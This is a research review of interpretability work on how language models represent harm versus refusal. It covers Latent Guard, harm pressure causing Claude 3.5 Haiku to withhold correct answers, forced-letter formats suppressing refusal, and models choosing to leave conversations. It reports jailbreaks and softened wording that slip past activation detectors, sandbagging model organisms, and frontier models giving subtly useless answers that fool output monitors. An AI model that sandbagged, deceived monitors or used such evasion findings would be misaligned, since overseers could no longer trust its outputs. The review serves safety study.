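They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The harmful instructions that a model refused formed one reference cluster, and the harmless instructions that it answered formed another. The test cases were harmful instructions that the model mistakenly answered and harmless ones that it mistakenly refused. An answered harmful instruction should fall near the refused harmful cluster at a token position that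 represents harmfulness, but near the answered harmless cluster at one that represents the decision to refuse or answer.

At the last token of the instruction, the mistakes were grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, while at the last token of the prompt they were grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues also checked the tokens between these two positions and those just before the end of the instruction. The last token of the instruction was the only position where both kinds of mistake were grouped by harmfulness in every model.

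The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the result at the end of the prompt, and clustering cannot rule it out. That position might also represent harmfulness, and the model might have misjudged these instructions. If the model mistook a harmless question for a dangerous one, it would refuse, and the activation there would land in the harmful cluster.

Token order also guarantees some of the separation. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so activity at the end of the instruction cannot depend on a decision the model first makes at the later template tokens.

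### Asking about harm while steering

The harmfulness direction is the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, measured at the last token of the instruction. The refusal direction is the difference in mean activations between refused and accepted instructions, measured at the last token of the prompt. Adding either direction causes refusals, so refusals alone cannot show what each one represents.

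Zhao and colleagues designed a "reply inversion task", in which the prompt states what a user wants to do and asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Models normally respond to harmful requests with negative or apologetic words, but here recognising harm requires an affirmative one. A direction that represents harm should therefore push the model towards "Certainly", while one that triggers the language of refusal should push it towards "No".

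| What the user wants | Answer without steering | After steering on harmfulness | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Something harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction made the model label a harmless request as harmful, even though this required an affirmative word instead of a refusing one. This is strong evidence that the direction does more than trigger refusals.

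The results for refusal are weaker than they first appear. On harmful requests, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". If this answer reflected the model's judgement, the direction would have made a harmful request seem safe. The direction probably just makes "No" more likely, whatever the question. In that case, the unchanged "No" on harmless requests does not show that the model's judgement was unaffected, because any increase in perceived harm would have had to overcome the push towards "No". Neutral answer labels, such as A and B, would make a cleaner test.

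A reader raised a related objection in the comments on the researchers' summary, and Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the "refusal rate" they had plotted for this task was how often the model answered "No". They added that the refusal direction may produce refusal words directly rather than make the model decline in any deeper sense.

Steering on harmfulness has also had uneven effects in later models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test and reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and, at first, 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. A stricter Llama run, which compared the harm direction with random directions of the same size, reversed none and pushed the replies towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore better for Qwen than for newer Llama models.

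### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues also used the clusters to score jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks generally moved activations at the end of the prompt to the accepted side, but for some kinds of jailbreak, activations at the end of the instruction still lay well inside the harmful cluster. Further training that taught models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on how they represented harm internally.

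This led to a detector called Latent Guard, which compares the activation at the last token of an instruction with the harmful and harmless clusters, and flags the instruction if the activation is closer to the harmful one. A system could then cut off the reply even if the model was about to comply. Zhao and colleagues tested it on persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2. Latent Guard classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. It also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused.

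Models probably represent harm in a more complex way than a single pair of clusters. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, a technical report with main experiments by Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace, tracks separate directions for different kinds of harm through 39 stages of training in OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The directions never merged into one, but they shared a structured region of the activation space. Something that responds to one kind of harm may therefore miss another.

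### What refusal uses from a model's moral knowledge

Recognising harm is only one part of telling right from wrong. Reblitz-Richardson asked how much of a model's wider moral knowledge affects its refusals, and tested OLMo-3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. Reblitz-Richardson located that knowledge by comparing activations on morally loaded and neutral texts from three collections of stories, fables and everyday statements. In one typical pair, a driver stops to help a fallen cyclist in the morally loaded text, and slows down behind a cyclist and waits for the light in the neutral one.

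OLMo-3 was the main test case because Ai2 has released versions from throughout its training. Its moral directions had almost reached their final pretraining form before the model learned to act as an assistant. Fine-tuning then rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model, so the model learned most of it after pretraining.

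The main experiment used 42 pairs of similar requests, such as planning to embezzle an employer's money and planning to manage it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson replaced the activations from one request with those from the other in its pair, and measured how far this moved the reading along the refusal direction. A second measurement used a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the swap but transferred only the part of the activations along a few moral directions. The table shows how much of the full swap's effect each limited swap reproduced.

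| Moral directions transferred | Effect on refusal reproduced | Effect on judgement reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

Transferring more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Transferring the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Random directions reproduced almost nothing. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo uses the model's perception of harm and little of its other moral knowledge.

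The 95% interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39), and by the study's estimate, about 140 pairs would be needed to resolve the difference. The harm direction also accounts for only a third of the full effect. Most of the change in OLMo's refusal reading comes from something other than harm as this direction measures it or general moral content.

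The other models gave different results. In Qwen, the moral directions reproduced 54% of the effect on refusal and the harm direction alone reproduced 38%, but with only 19 pairs the study could not determine how broad the influence was. In Llama, the moral directions at layer 12 reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so refusal in Llama seems to use moral content broadly. At the same layer in OLMo, they reproduced 43% of the effect on refusal and 53% of the effect on judgement, a smaller gap than in the main experiment. The two models therefore differ most clearly in refusal, where moral content carried about twice as much of the effect in Llama as in OLMo.

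The evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational, and the angle between its refusal and harm directions depends heavily on where researchers measure it. At the end of the instruction, the cosine between them was 0.977, but the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts, so this is close to comparing a direction with itself. During the model's written reasoning, the cosine was 0.49. The study's figure of 0.16 compares harm at the instruction with refusal at a later point. The angle can also vary by layer. *HARC* (2026), which trains models to couple the two directions, reports that in Llama-3.1-8B they diverge most in the late layers.

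### Moral judgement after refusal is removed

If refusal and moral judgement are separate, ablating the refusal direction should leave judgement intact. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 48 moral scenarios in which the model had to choose between given answers, and used a separate set of harmful requests to measure how well the ablation worked.

| Model | Refusal rate, before and after | Judgement accuracy, before and after |
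|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.575 → 0.00 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 → 0.475 | 0.75 → 0.604 |

The changes in OLMo and Qwen were within the range that ablating random directions produced. Llama's correct answers fell from 36 to 29, even though it still refused about half of the harmful requests.

Three controls suggest that Llama's drop in accuracy is specific to the refusal direction. Ablating random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 0.747, with a spread of 0.007, and doubling the strength lowered it to 0.74. Ablating a direction for the assistant's characteristic voice left it at 0.75. Ablating the refusal direction at half strength led to four fewer correct answers while the refusal rate stayed at 0.90, so the drop in accuracy was not a result of Llama no longer refusing.

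Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that Llama's refusal depends on broad moral content and is determined early in the network. Replacing harmful content with harmless content lowered Llama's refusal reading at layers 8, 12 and 14, but had no reliable effect at layer 16. In OLMo, the same replacement still lowered the reading at layer 16. A refusal direction computed from Llama would therefore include moral content, and ablating that direction would remove the moral content along with refusal. This explanation fits the half-strength result, but it was proposed after the fact and rests on a few models that also differ in training data and design.

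The angle between the refusal and judgement directions would not have predicted that Llama would be the exception. At the last token of the prompt, the cosine between the two directions was 0.10 in OLMo, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama. Llama had the lowest cosine, yet it was the only model whose judgement clearly suffered. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low values in OLMo and Llama as active separation, but unrelated directions often have cosines of 0.1 or more at that position, because activations there vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions.

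The scenarios also test moral judgement in general, not whether the models recognise harmful requests from users. OLMo and Qwen probably still recognise such requests after the ablation, but this experiment is only indirect evidence for that.

### When both readings fall together

Zhao and colleagues found harmful requests that a model answered while still registering the harm, whereas Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found many where the model registered much less of it. Karne worded each of 647 harmful requests indirectly, directly and bluntly. Language models checked that the intent stayed the same, and human annotators confirmed this on a sample.

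Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, complied at least once in eight attempts with 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. In total, it refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer form. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they compared it with the original request, so the softer wording had not just turned them into milder questions.

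Karne measured the harm reading at the end of the instruction, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The reading for refused requests ranged from 3.1 when they were indirect to 4.9 when they were blunt. For answered requests, it stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 at every level of directness. For the 344 requests that the model began to answer when they were softened, the reading fell by 3.8 standard deviations from the blunt version to the softer one. Karne reports the same pattern for the refusal direction.

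This partly conflicts with the clustering result, in which harmful instructions that the model answered still lay near the harmful cluster. However, Zhao and colleagues tested which cluster was closer, while Karne measured how strong the reading was, and a reading of 1.2 is raised but weak. The model may recognise some requests as harmful and still answer them, and answer others because it barely recognises the harm.

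That second group is a problem for Latent Guard. Karne rebuilt the detector and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. It caught 66% of the indirect requests that the model refused, but only 24% (83 of 344) of those that the model answered because of their softer wording. A looser threshold on the harm reading that would flag 10% of ordinary prompts still missed half of the answered indirect requests.

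Harm and refusal readings can rise and fall together even if the model represents harm and refusal separately. If refusal depends partly on recognising harm, anything that weakens that recognition should also weaken refusal. Wording could also affect each one separately. Karne found signs of this in Qwen3Guard, a model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. Steering it from indirect towards blunt wording raised the share of answered indirect requests that it flagged from 26% to 100%. When Karne removed the harm component from the steering direction, steering still raised the share to 85% but barely changed the harm reading. Karne did not run this experiment on Gemma, so it is unclear whether wording affects refusal in the same way.

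### Harm that builds up over a conversation

In a long conversation, a user may work towards something harmful through messages that each look innocent. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied attacks of up to ten turns on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used three published attack methods and computed harmfulness directions from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals on matching topics.

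As the conversations went on, the harmfulness directions became better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones. They worked best when the model had the full history, so the signal did not come from the latest message alone. The attacks still got harmful answers from the model. The harmfulness directions had a weak cosine similarity to a refusal-related direction, and Husieva and Alvarez conclude that the attacks do not work by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

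The refusal-related direction is the weak point of this comparison. It is the difference between activations on successful and failed attacks, measured at the token that ends the user's turn. Because both groups pursue harmful goals, harm and refusal are much less confounded than usual, but an attack can fail for reasons other than refusal. The direction was also less stable across models and attack methods, and a noisy direction will have a low cosine similarity with almost any other direction.

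Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later messages may state the harmful aim more explicitly, which might also explain the better separation late in a conversation. This explanation would fit Karne's finding that blunt wording raises the harm reading. They did not steer or ablate anything, so Husieva and Alvarez's study cannot show that a model recognised the harm and failed to use it.

### Separate representations can still be connected

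Harm recognition and refusal may be separate representations, with the first influencing the second. Steering on harmfulness produces refusals, which would not happen if the two were causally unconnected. But steering on harmfulness also made models answer "Certainly" where steering on refusal made them answer "No", which would be hard to explain if they were the same representation.

A further experiment on OLMo suggests that moral judgement can also influence refusal. Reblitz-Richardson ablated the judgement direction at a single layer, which raised the number of refusals from 62 to 74 out of 100 harmful requests. No request changed from refusal to compliance, and ablating five random directions changed nothing. In the reverse test, ablating the refusal direction at that layer had no detectable effect on judgement, but it did not remove refusal either. It turned 33 compliant replies into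 refusals and 17 refusals into compliant ones, so the two tests fall short of a clean double dissociation. The judgement direction might also affect refusal because it overlaps with the refusal mechanism, rather than because the model uses moral judgement to decide whether to refuse.

A reasoning model can write a chain of thought after recognising harm and before refusing. When Reblitz-Richardson gave GPT-OSS reasoning that described a harmless request as harmful, the model refused in all seven cases. Reasoning that argued harmful requests were harmless turned six of ten refusals into compliance, and five of ten in a repeat. The samples are small, and the results do not show whether the reasoning changed the model's recognition of harm, its decision to refuse, or both.

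A direction that represents only the decision to refuse would make such cases easier to interpret. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares a refusing reply and a complying reply to the same harmful prompt, which cancels out the harmfulness of the request. But every refusal in that study uses the same fixed text, so the resulting direction may represent that wording and miss other ways of refusing.

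The differences between models also affect how to interpret later experiments on exit and withholding. If ablating Llama 3.1's refusal direction removes either behaviour, the cause could be that the behaviour shares a decision step with refusal, or that the ablation damaged the model's moral judgement. The second explanation is less likely in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, though directly checking that the altered model still recognises harmful requests would be better than relying on 48 moral scenarios.

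## Withholding the right answer without refusing

If harm recognition and refusal are separate, a model might avoid helping with harm without refusing in its reply. Goel and colleagues traced one such case, a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, through a model's internals and found that it depends on a feature that is also active in ordinary refusals. This is the most direct evidence that refusal and another form of harm-avoidance share an internal component.

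### Harm pressure

Goel and colleagues at Anthropic put together 129 questions with two answer options each, and paired every question with a statement that the user meant to do harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, answered all 129 correctly without the statements, but only 62 (48.1%) with a statement in front of each question. Goel and colleagues call this effect "harm pressure". The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, still scored 100% with the statements in place, so the extra text doesn't simply make the questions harder.

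A score of 48.1% is ambiguous, because guessing between two options gives about 50%. A model that identified the right answer and always gave the other one would score close to zero. Psychologists use this reasoning to detect faked impairment, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied it to three small models answering ten-option questions. None of them scored significantly below chance in any of four subjects when told to underperform. Llama-3-8B shifted most of its answers to options E and F, regardless of which option was right. The other two models scored as low as 2–3% when told to pick the least likely answer, so they could avoid right answers but did not do so when told only to underperform.

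Haiku's score could therefore come from deliberate wrong answers on about half the questions, from guessing, or from a preference for one letter. All three leave the user in much the same position, because an answer that is right half the time doesn't help them choose between two options. Answers that were always wrong would help, since the user could pick the other option.

### Where the right answer gets lost

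Goel and colleagues considered three explanations. The harmful statement might change which answer the model represents as correct. The model might select the right answer as usual before a later step flips it. Or something might stop the model from selecting the right answer.

To tell these apart, they needed to know how Haiku normally answers multiple-choice questions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had worked this out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* for a question about the year the Second World War ended. A "correct answer" feature was active on the tokens of the right option. When the model had to give a letter, certain attention heads attended to the option with this feature and copied forward that option's letter. Weakening the feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one changed the model's answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe,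 Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) also traced the choice of letter to attention in a few middle layers.

**The model still represents the right answer.** Goel and colleagues added up the activation of the "correct answer" feature over each option. The harmful statement lowered the right option's total, but that total was still higher than the wrong option's in 93% of cases. This makes the first explanation unlikely for most questions.

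The test assumes that the feature tracks what the model treats as correct, but a LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, gives a reason for caution. Llama 3 models used nearly the same attention heads whether the question came before or after the options. When the options come first, the model processes them before seeing the question, so no feature at that point can mark the right one. According to the post, which tested only Llama 3, such a feature may still play a supporting role. In Haiku, the steering results show that the feature affects the answer, though other things may too.

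Under harm pressure, the answer-selecting heads often attended more to the wrong option than to the right one, and they carried the wrong option's letter forward. The model therefore does not select the right answer and then switch at a late step. If it did, these heads would still attend mostly to the right option.

**Refusal features interfere with the selection.** Goel and colleagues tested the third explanation, the only one left, by breaking the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

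### How refusal lowers attention to the right answer

An attention head gives each available token a score, and tokens with higher scores pass on more of their content. The score depends on the residual stream in two places: the position where the model is about to answer, called the query side, and the token it may draw on, called the key side. Kamath and colleagues wrote each side as a sum of features, which turns the score into a sum over pairs:

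score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ) + remainder

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature fᵢ on the query side, bⱼ is the activation of feature gⱼ on the key side, and W is a matrix set by the head's weights. The remainder covers constant terms and anything the features don't capture. Each pair of features can raise or lower the score.

On ordinary questions, a query feature for needing a multiple-choice answer interacts with the "correct answer" feature and raises the score of the right option. This still happens under harm pressure, but a competing interaction lowers the score. It occurs between a query feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect" and key features that respond to harmful phrases. In a broad collection of texts, the "refuse and redirect" feature is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

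To judge the size of this effect, the researchers calculated how 1,000 random pairs of features interacted in a typical answer-selecting head. The interaction between "refuse and redirect" and harm detection was 3.4 standard deviations below the average. "Refuse and redirect" interacted negligibly with the "correct answer" feature.

This can produce a wrong letter, as an invented example shows. Suppose the question is which of two foods is poisonous to dogs, and the right option scores 3 and the wrong one 1. If the head attends only to these two options, softmax gives the right one 88% of the attention. If the user then states a harmful purpose, and the interaction between refusal and harm lowers the poisonous food's score by 2.5, the scores become 0.5 and 1, and the right option's share drops to 38%.

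Goel and colleagues found that the heads attend less to the option that looks harmful, which is also the right answer when someone asks which food is poisonous. They had asked whether the model withholds answers strategically, by reasoning in several steps about how to keep them from the user, but this mechanism doesn't need such reasoning.

### Reversing the effect

If this account is correct, changing the features involved should bring the right answers back. The table shows what happened.

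| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No harmful purpose stated | 100% |
| Harmful purpose stated | 48.1% |
| "Refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93% |
| Harm detection increased on the wrong option | 81% |
| Harm detection suppressed on the right option | No consistent recovery |

Suppressing the single refusal feature reversed nearly all of the effect, and attention moved back to the right option. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads had the same result, which supports the view that the feature acts through attention. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain this, since a damaged model would be more likely to guess than to recover 93% accuracy.

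Increasing harm detection on the wrong option can return attention to the right one, because attention depends on the options' relative scores. In the invented example, subtracting 2.5 from the wrong option's score too gives scores of 0.5 and −1.5, and the right option again gets 88% of the attention. Haiku's result also counts against the idea that harm pressure just makes it default to a favourite letter, because the outcome depended on which option looked more harmful.

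By the same arithmetic, suppressing harm detection on the right option should also have worked, but it didn't. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model's assessment of harm is more spread out than its "refuse and redirect" feature and may build up over many layers. If so, adding one strong harm feature to an option can be enough to drive attention away from it, while removing one of several leaves the others in place. Consistent with this, the successful harm intervention required steering at more and earlier layers than the refusal intervention. Another possibility is that part of the harm signal lies in the remainder that the features miss, which also interacted with "refuse and redirect".

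In Haiku, the interference comes before the model has settled on a letter, as it does in models that researchers have deliberately made to underperform. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, found that early layers encode the intention to underperform along one direction, and that a later layer uses it when settling on an answer. Resetting that direction at a single layer in between restored the lost ability in 28 of 33 runs across three kinds of underperforming model.

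Anthropic's interpretability team published the harm-pressure study in a collection of short updates, which it asked readers to treat like early experiments a colleague presents at a lab meeting. The study covers one model and one narrow format. Goel and colleagues left for later work both the asymmetry and the 7% of cases in which the "correct answer" feature was stronger on the wrong option. Outside researchers can't repeat the interventions because Haiku's weights are not public.

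### What refusal and withholding share

The study gives stronger evidence of a link between refusal and withholding than a similarity between directions would, because the researchers intervened on the feature. When they suppressed the feature, the right answers returned even though the harmful statement was still in the prompt. A feature associated with refusal therefore helps to cause wrong answers that contain no refusal.

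The evidence for a link to ordinary refusals is weaker, because it rests only on the texts in which the feature is active. A full test would also suppress the feature on ordinary harmful requests and count how often Haiku still refused. The feature may be specific to replies that offer a substitute, in which case withholding would have more in common with deflection than with a flat refusal. It is also unclear how the feature relates to the refusal direction in open models.

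Goel and colleagues found hints that the same mechanism works outside multiple-choice questions. They searched for other features that interact negatively with "refuse and redirect" in the answer-selecting heads and found one for users listing medical symptoms. Haiku typically declines to diagnose such users and sends them to a doctor. They saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one. In both cases the model replaces what the user asked for with something else, as it does when it gives the wrong letter.

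The base model's perfect score suggests that withholding, like most of the refusal direction in OLMo-3, depends on training after pretraining. That training may have created the mechanism or extended an existing one to new situations.

### When a forced letter suppresses refusal

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026), a later study, seems to point the other way. It used WMDP, a public set of 3,668 four-option questions that test hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were given each question both with its options and as an open-ended question. Both models refused some of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. On the multiple-choice versions, they were about as accurate on questions they had refused in open-ended form as on the rest, so there was no sign that they were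 withholding right answers.

Instructing Llama to reply with a single letter made it much less likely to refuse. The researchers took questions that it usually refused when they were open-ended, listed the options, and measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", as 99.5% of its refusals did. This probability was about 0.5 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. Telling the model only that the question was multiple-choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

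The instruction also seems to affect how closely activations align with the refusal direction. At layer 11 of Llama, activations on the usually refused questions had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 when the questions were open-ended and 0.035 to 0.038 in the letter format, compared with about 0.03 for harmless prompts. Ablating the direction made the model less likely to refuse the open-ended questions but left the probabilities of the letters essentially unchanged.

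Epifantsev and colleagues argue that the model commits to an answer letter before a refusal can form. The probability of the right letter rose steeply at layers 15–18 in Llama, while in open-ended replies the probability of the refusal word rose gradually over layers 11–25. When they ablated the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of the right letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and that of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had neither effect.

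This suggests some competition between the letter and refusal, but the effect is small, and in Qwen the refusal word did not return. The ablated heads were in roughly layers 24–31, well after the letter had emerged, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether early commitment blocks refusal.

### Whether the two results conflict

Both studies used multiple-choice questions, but a refusal feature was active in Haiku, while Llama's refusal reading was close to that of a harmless prompt. This may be because the Haiku questions stated a harmful purpose, while the WMDP questions given to Llama cover dangerous subjects without mentioning what the user intends to do. A stated purpose may activate refusal features strongly enough to affect which letter the model chooses. The models also differ in size and safety training, and the studies measured refusal differently, using a single feature in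 Haiku and an average direction in Llama.

The comparisons differ too. Goel and colleagues compared each question with itself, while Epifantsev and colleagues compared questions that a model refused in open-ended form with different questions that it did not refuse. If the refused questions happened to be easier, the second comparison could hide a modest amount of withholding.

The ablation result in Llama does not show that refusal and withholding are separate either. If the model was not withholding answers, ablating the refusal direction could not restore any. A better test would add statements of harmful intent to the WMDP questions. If accuracy fell, ablating the refusal direction would show whether that direction was responsible for the drop.

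The two findings may fit together. An instruction to give only a letter leaves little room for an open refusal. In most cases the model may then just answer, but if a refusal feature is still active, it could affect which letter the model chooses. Nobody has yet shown both steps in one model.

### Avoiding an answer in other ways

Some models also withhold correct answers in free text. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some frontier models respond to malicious requests with content that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong or useless. These answers fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor in the study, while simple classifiers trained on the models' activations detected them reliably. But the classifiers may not rely on the same features as refusal.

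Training can also produce avoidance with almost no open refusal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained against activation classifiers that the researchers kept updating. The models shifted from harmful answers to deflection and to replies that seemed to comply but contained no usable instructions. At most 1% of responses were explicit refusals. Much of the remaining output was disrupted text, particularly from a Mistral model, so part of the apparent avoidance was a failure to write coherently.

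A model may use an unrelated tool to avoid answering. Ensign and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a tool that only produced a random word, to test whether having any tool available changed the model's behaviour. The model sometimes used the tool instead of answering directly. In one case it wrote that the tool would let it "sidestep the issue without giving any unwanted details", and mentioned content policies and harmful or graphic descriptions.

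This is an anecdote about one model, and the explanation a model gives for its behaviour may not be the real cause. But it complicates the study of exit, because a model that calls a useless tool to avoid answering may call an exit tool for the same reason. Some recorded exits could therefore be refusals in another form. The random-word tool was meant to be the control for the exit tool, but it failed because the model used it to avoid answering.

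## When models choose to leave a conversation

Researchers have found that models sometimes leave a conversation without having refused anything, and sometimes refuse a request but stay, although it is hard to measure how often either happens. Something other than refusal must therefore be able to lead a model to leave, and refusal alone is not always enough. These cases suggest, before anyone examines the models' activations, that exit is not just another way of refusing.

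### The exit feature in Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a tool for ending conversations in its consumer chat products. After Claude uses it, the user cannot send more messages in that chat, but can start a new one immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

Anthropic developed the feature mainly as exploratory work on AI welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests of their own that people should respect. The company was highly uncertain whether they do and presented the feature as a precaution with few drawbacks. In tests before release, Opus 4 had shown a strong preference against harmful tasks, "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and a tendency to end such conversations in simulations. It ended them mostly when users persisted after it had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them.

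Claude may leave a conversation only as a last resort, after it has tried several times to redirect the conversation and failed, or when the user asks it to end the chat. It must stay if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Ensign and colleagues report that its instructions in July 2025 also required it to give an explicit warning before leaving.

Anthropic has since begun using the feature to enforce rules on users. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, bans abusive behaviour towards the company's models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the ban covers "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and model testing. The main penalty is ending the conversation, according to Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down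 on people who bully Claude* (2026).

Claude's ability to end conversations also seems to have spread to more products. In April 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, still lacked it. Claude Mythos Preview consistently raised this as a concern in long interviews, according to *Section 5*, an online summary of the welfare assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. By November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* reported that Claude could end extreme conversations in Claude Code as well as on Claude.ai. In October, Goa (2026) noted in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that Anthropic had published no figures on how often Claude leaves.

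Even with such figures, the product would be a poor place to compare exit with refusal. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should exit over harmful requests only after refusing or redirecting the user several times. The rules impose this order however the model represents the two behaviours. A better comparison needs models that may leave for any reason.

### Three ways to offer an exit

Ensign and colleagues gave unaltered models that freedom, and offered the exit in three ways.

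| Method | Where the model reads about the exit | What counts as leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | In a tool description, before the conversation | Calling the tool |
| String | In the system prompt | Writing SWITCHCONVERSATION |
| Inserted question | In a temporary user message after its reply | Answering with the symbol for switching |

The researchers described the tool and the string in almost the same words, telling the model it could use them if it would prefer to switch to a new interaction and have its context cleared. The inserted question was longer, and they presented it as a well-being check that listed feeling disrespected, upset or uncomfortable as possible reasons to switch. Some models favour an option because of its position, so the researchers used one version of the question that listed leaving first and another that listed continuing first.

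All three texts also stated, truthfully, that the model's choice would not affect the current conversation. The exits in this study are therefore more like survey answers than actual departures. Qwen3-8B often wrote in its reasoning that this was "just a check". Qwen2.5-7B's output did not always reflect this. In one run it called the tool 13 times, wrote that its attempts had failed, and then wrote the story the user wanted.

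### How often unaltered models leave

To estimate exit rates in real use, Ensign and colleagues took conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT. WildChat contains chats that users shared in return for free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and ShareGPT contains ChatGPT logs that users posted on a website. Three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 2B and GLM-4 32B) wrote a new reply to every user message, and the researchers counted the conversations in which the model left at least once. The raw rates ranged from 0.28% to 32%, depending on the model, the method and the collection.

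These rates are probably too high, partly because models sometimes misread the inserted question. If a user has been asking for translations, the model may treat the question as the next text to translate. If a user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the document, the model may take the question for the document. In WildChat, Qwen2.5-7B appeared to prefer leaving in 8,319 cases, but 1,852 of them (22%) were mistakes of this kind.

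Another reason is that the earlier replies in each conversation came from OpenAI's models. When Ensign and colleagues put replies by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 into the context before asking other models whether they wanted to leave, exit rates rose by up to four times. This may be partly because GPT-4 usually replied "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", and other models often left after seeing this sentence. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were more varied and had a similar effect, which the researchers could not explain. If reading a refusal makes a model more likely to leave, refusals and exits could rise together without sharing a decision step.

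After correcting for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate that real-world exit rates are between 0.06% and 7%. This is probably low, because it applies the largest distortion they saw to every model. It is also rough, because they measured that distortion only with the inserted question and on artificial prompts, and they counted misreadings in only one model.

Those artificial prompts came from BailBench, which Ensign and colleagues built because real conversations were a poor basis for comparing models. A few subjects dominated the exits in those conversations, including sexual content (3,614 conversations) and dying fish (728 conversations, probably all from one user). BailBench has 163 categories with ten prompts each. DeepSeek R1 wrote the prompts, and the researchers edited the selection by hand. Most ask for something harmful, often in terms deliberately exaggerated to rule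 out a charitable reading.

Each model answered every prompt ten times with each method. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. Every BailBench conversation starts with a single user message, so the test set doesn't include the persistent requests or long-running abuse that Anthropic built its feature to handle.

### Leaving without refusing, and refusing without leaving

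Models left 0–13% of the real conversations without having refused. On BailBench, this rate was at most 10% for all but a few unusual models, and below 2% for most. Jailbreaks tended to raise it.

The upper figures are less reliable than they look. Misread questions probably inflate the 13% more than they inflate the overall exit rate, because models rarely refuse to translate a sentence or summarise a document. An automated classifier also identified the refusals, and any deflection it missed would count as a reply without refusal.

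A model that leaves using the tool or the string may write nothing else, which leaves no reply to check for a refusal. Ensign and colleagues therefore ran the models again without an exit to see how often they refused each prompt. To estimate how often a model leaves without refusing, they multiplied the chance of leaving by the chance of not refusing. This is correct only if leaving and refusing are independent for a given prompt. Suppose a model would refuse a request half the time, and leaves in exactly those cases. Its true rate of leaving without refusing is zero, but the calculation gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

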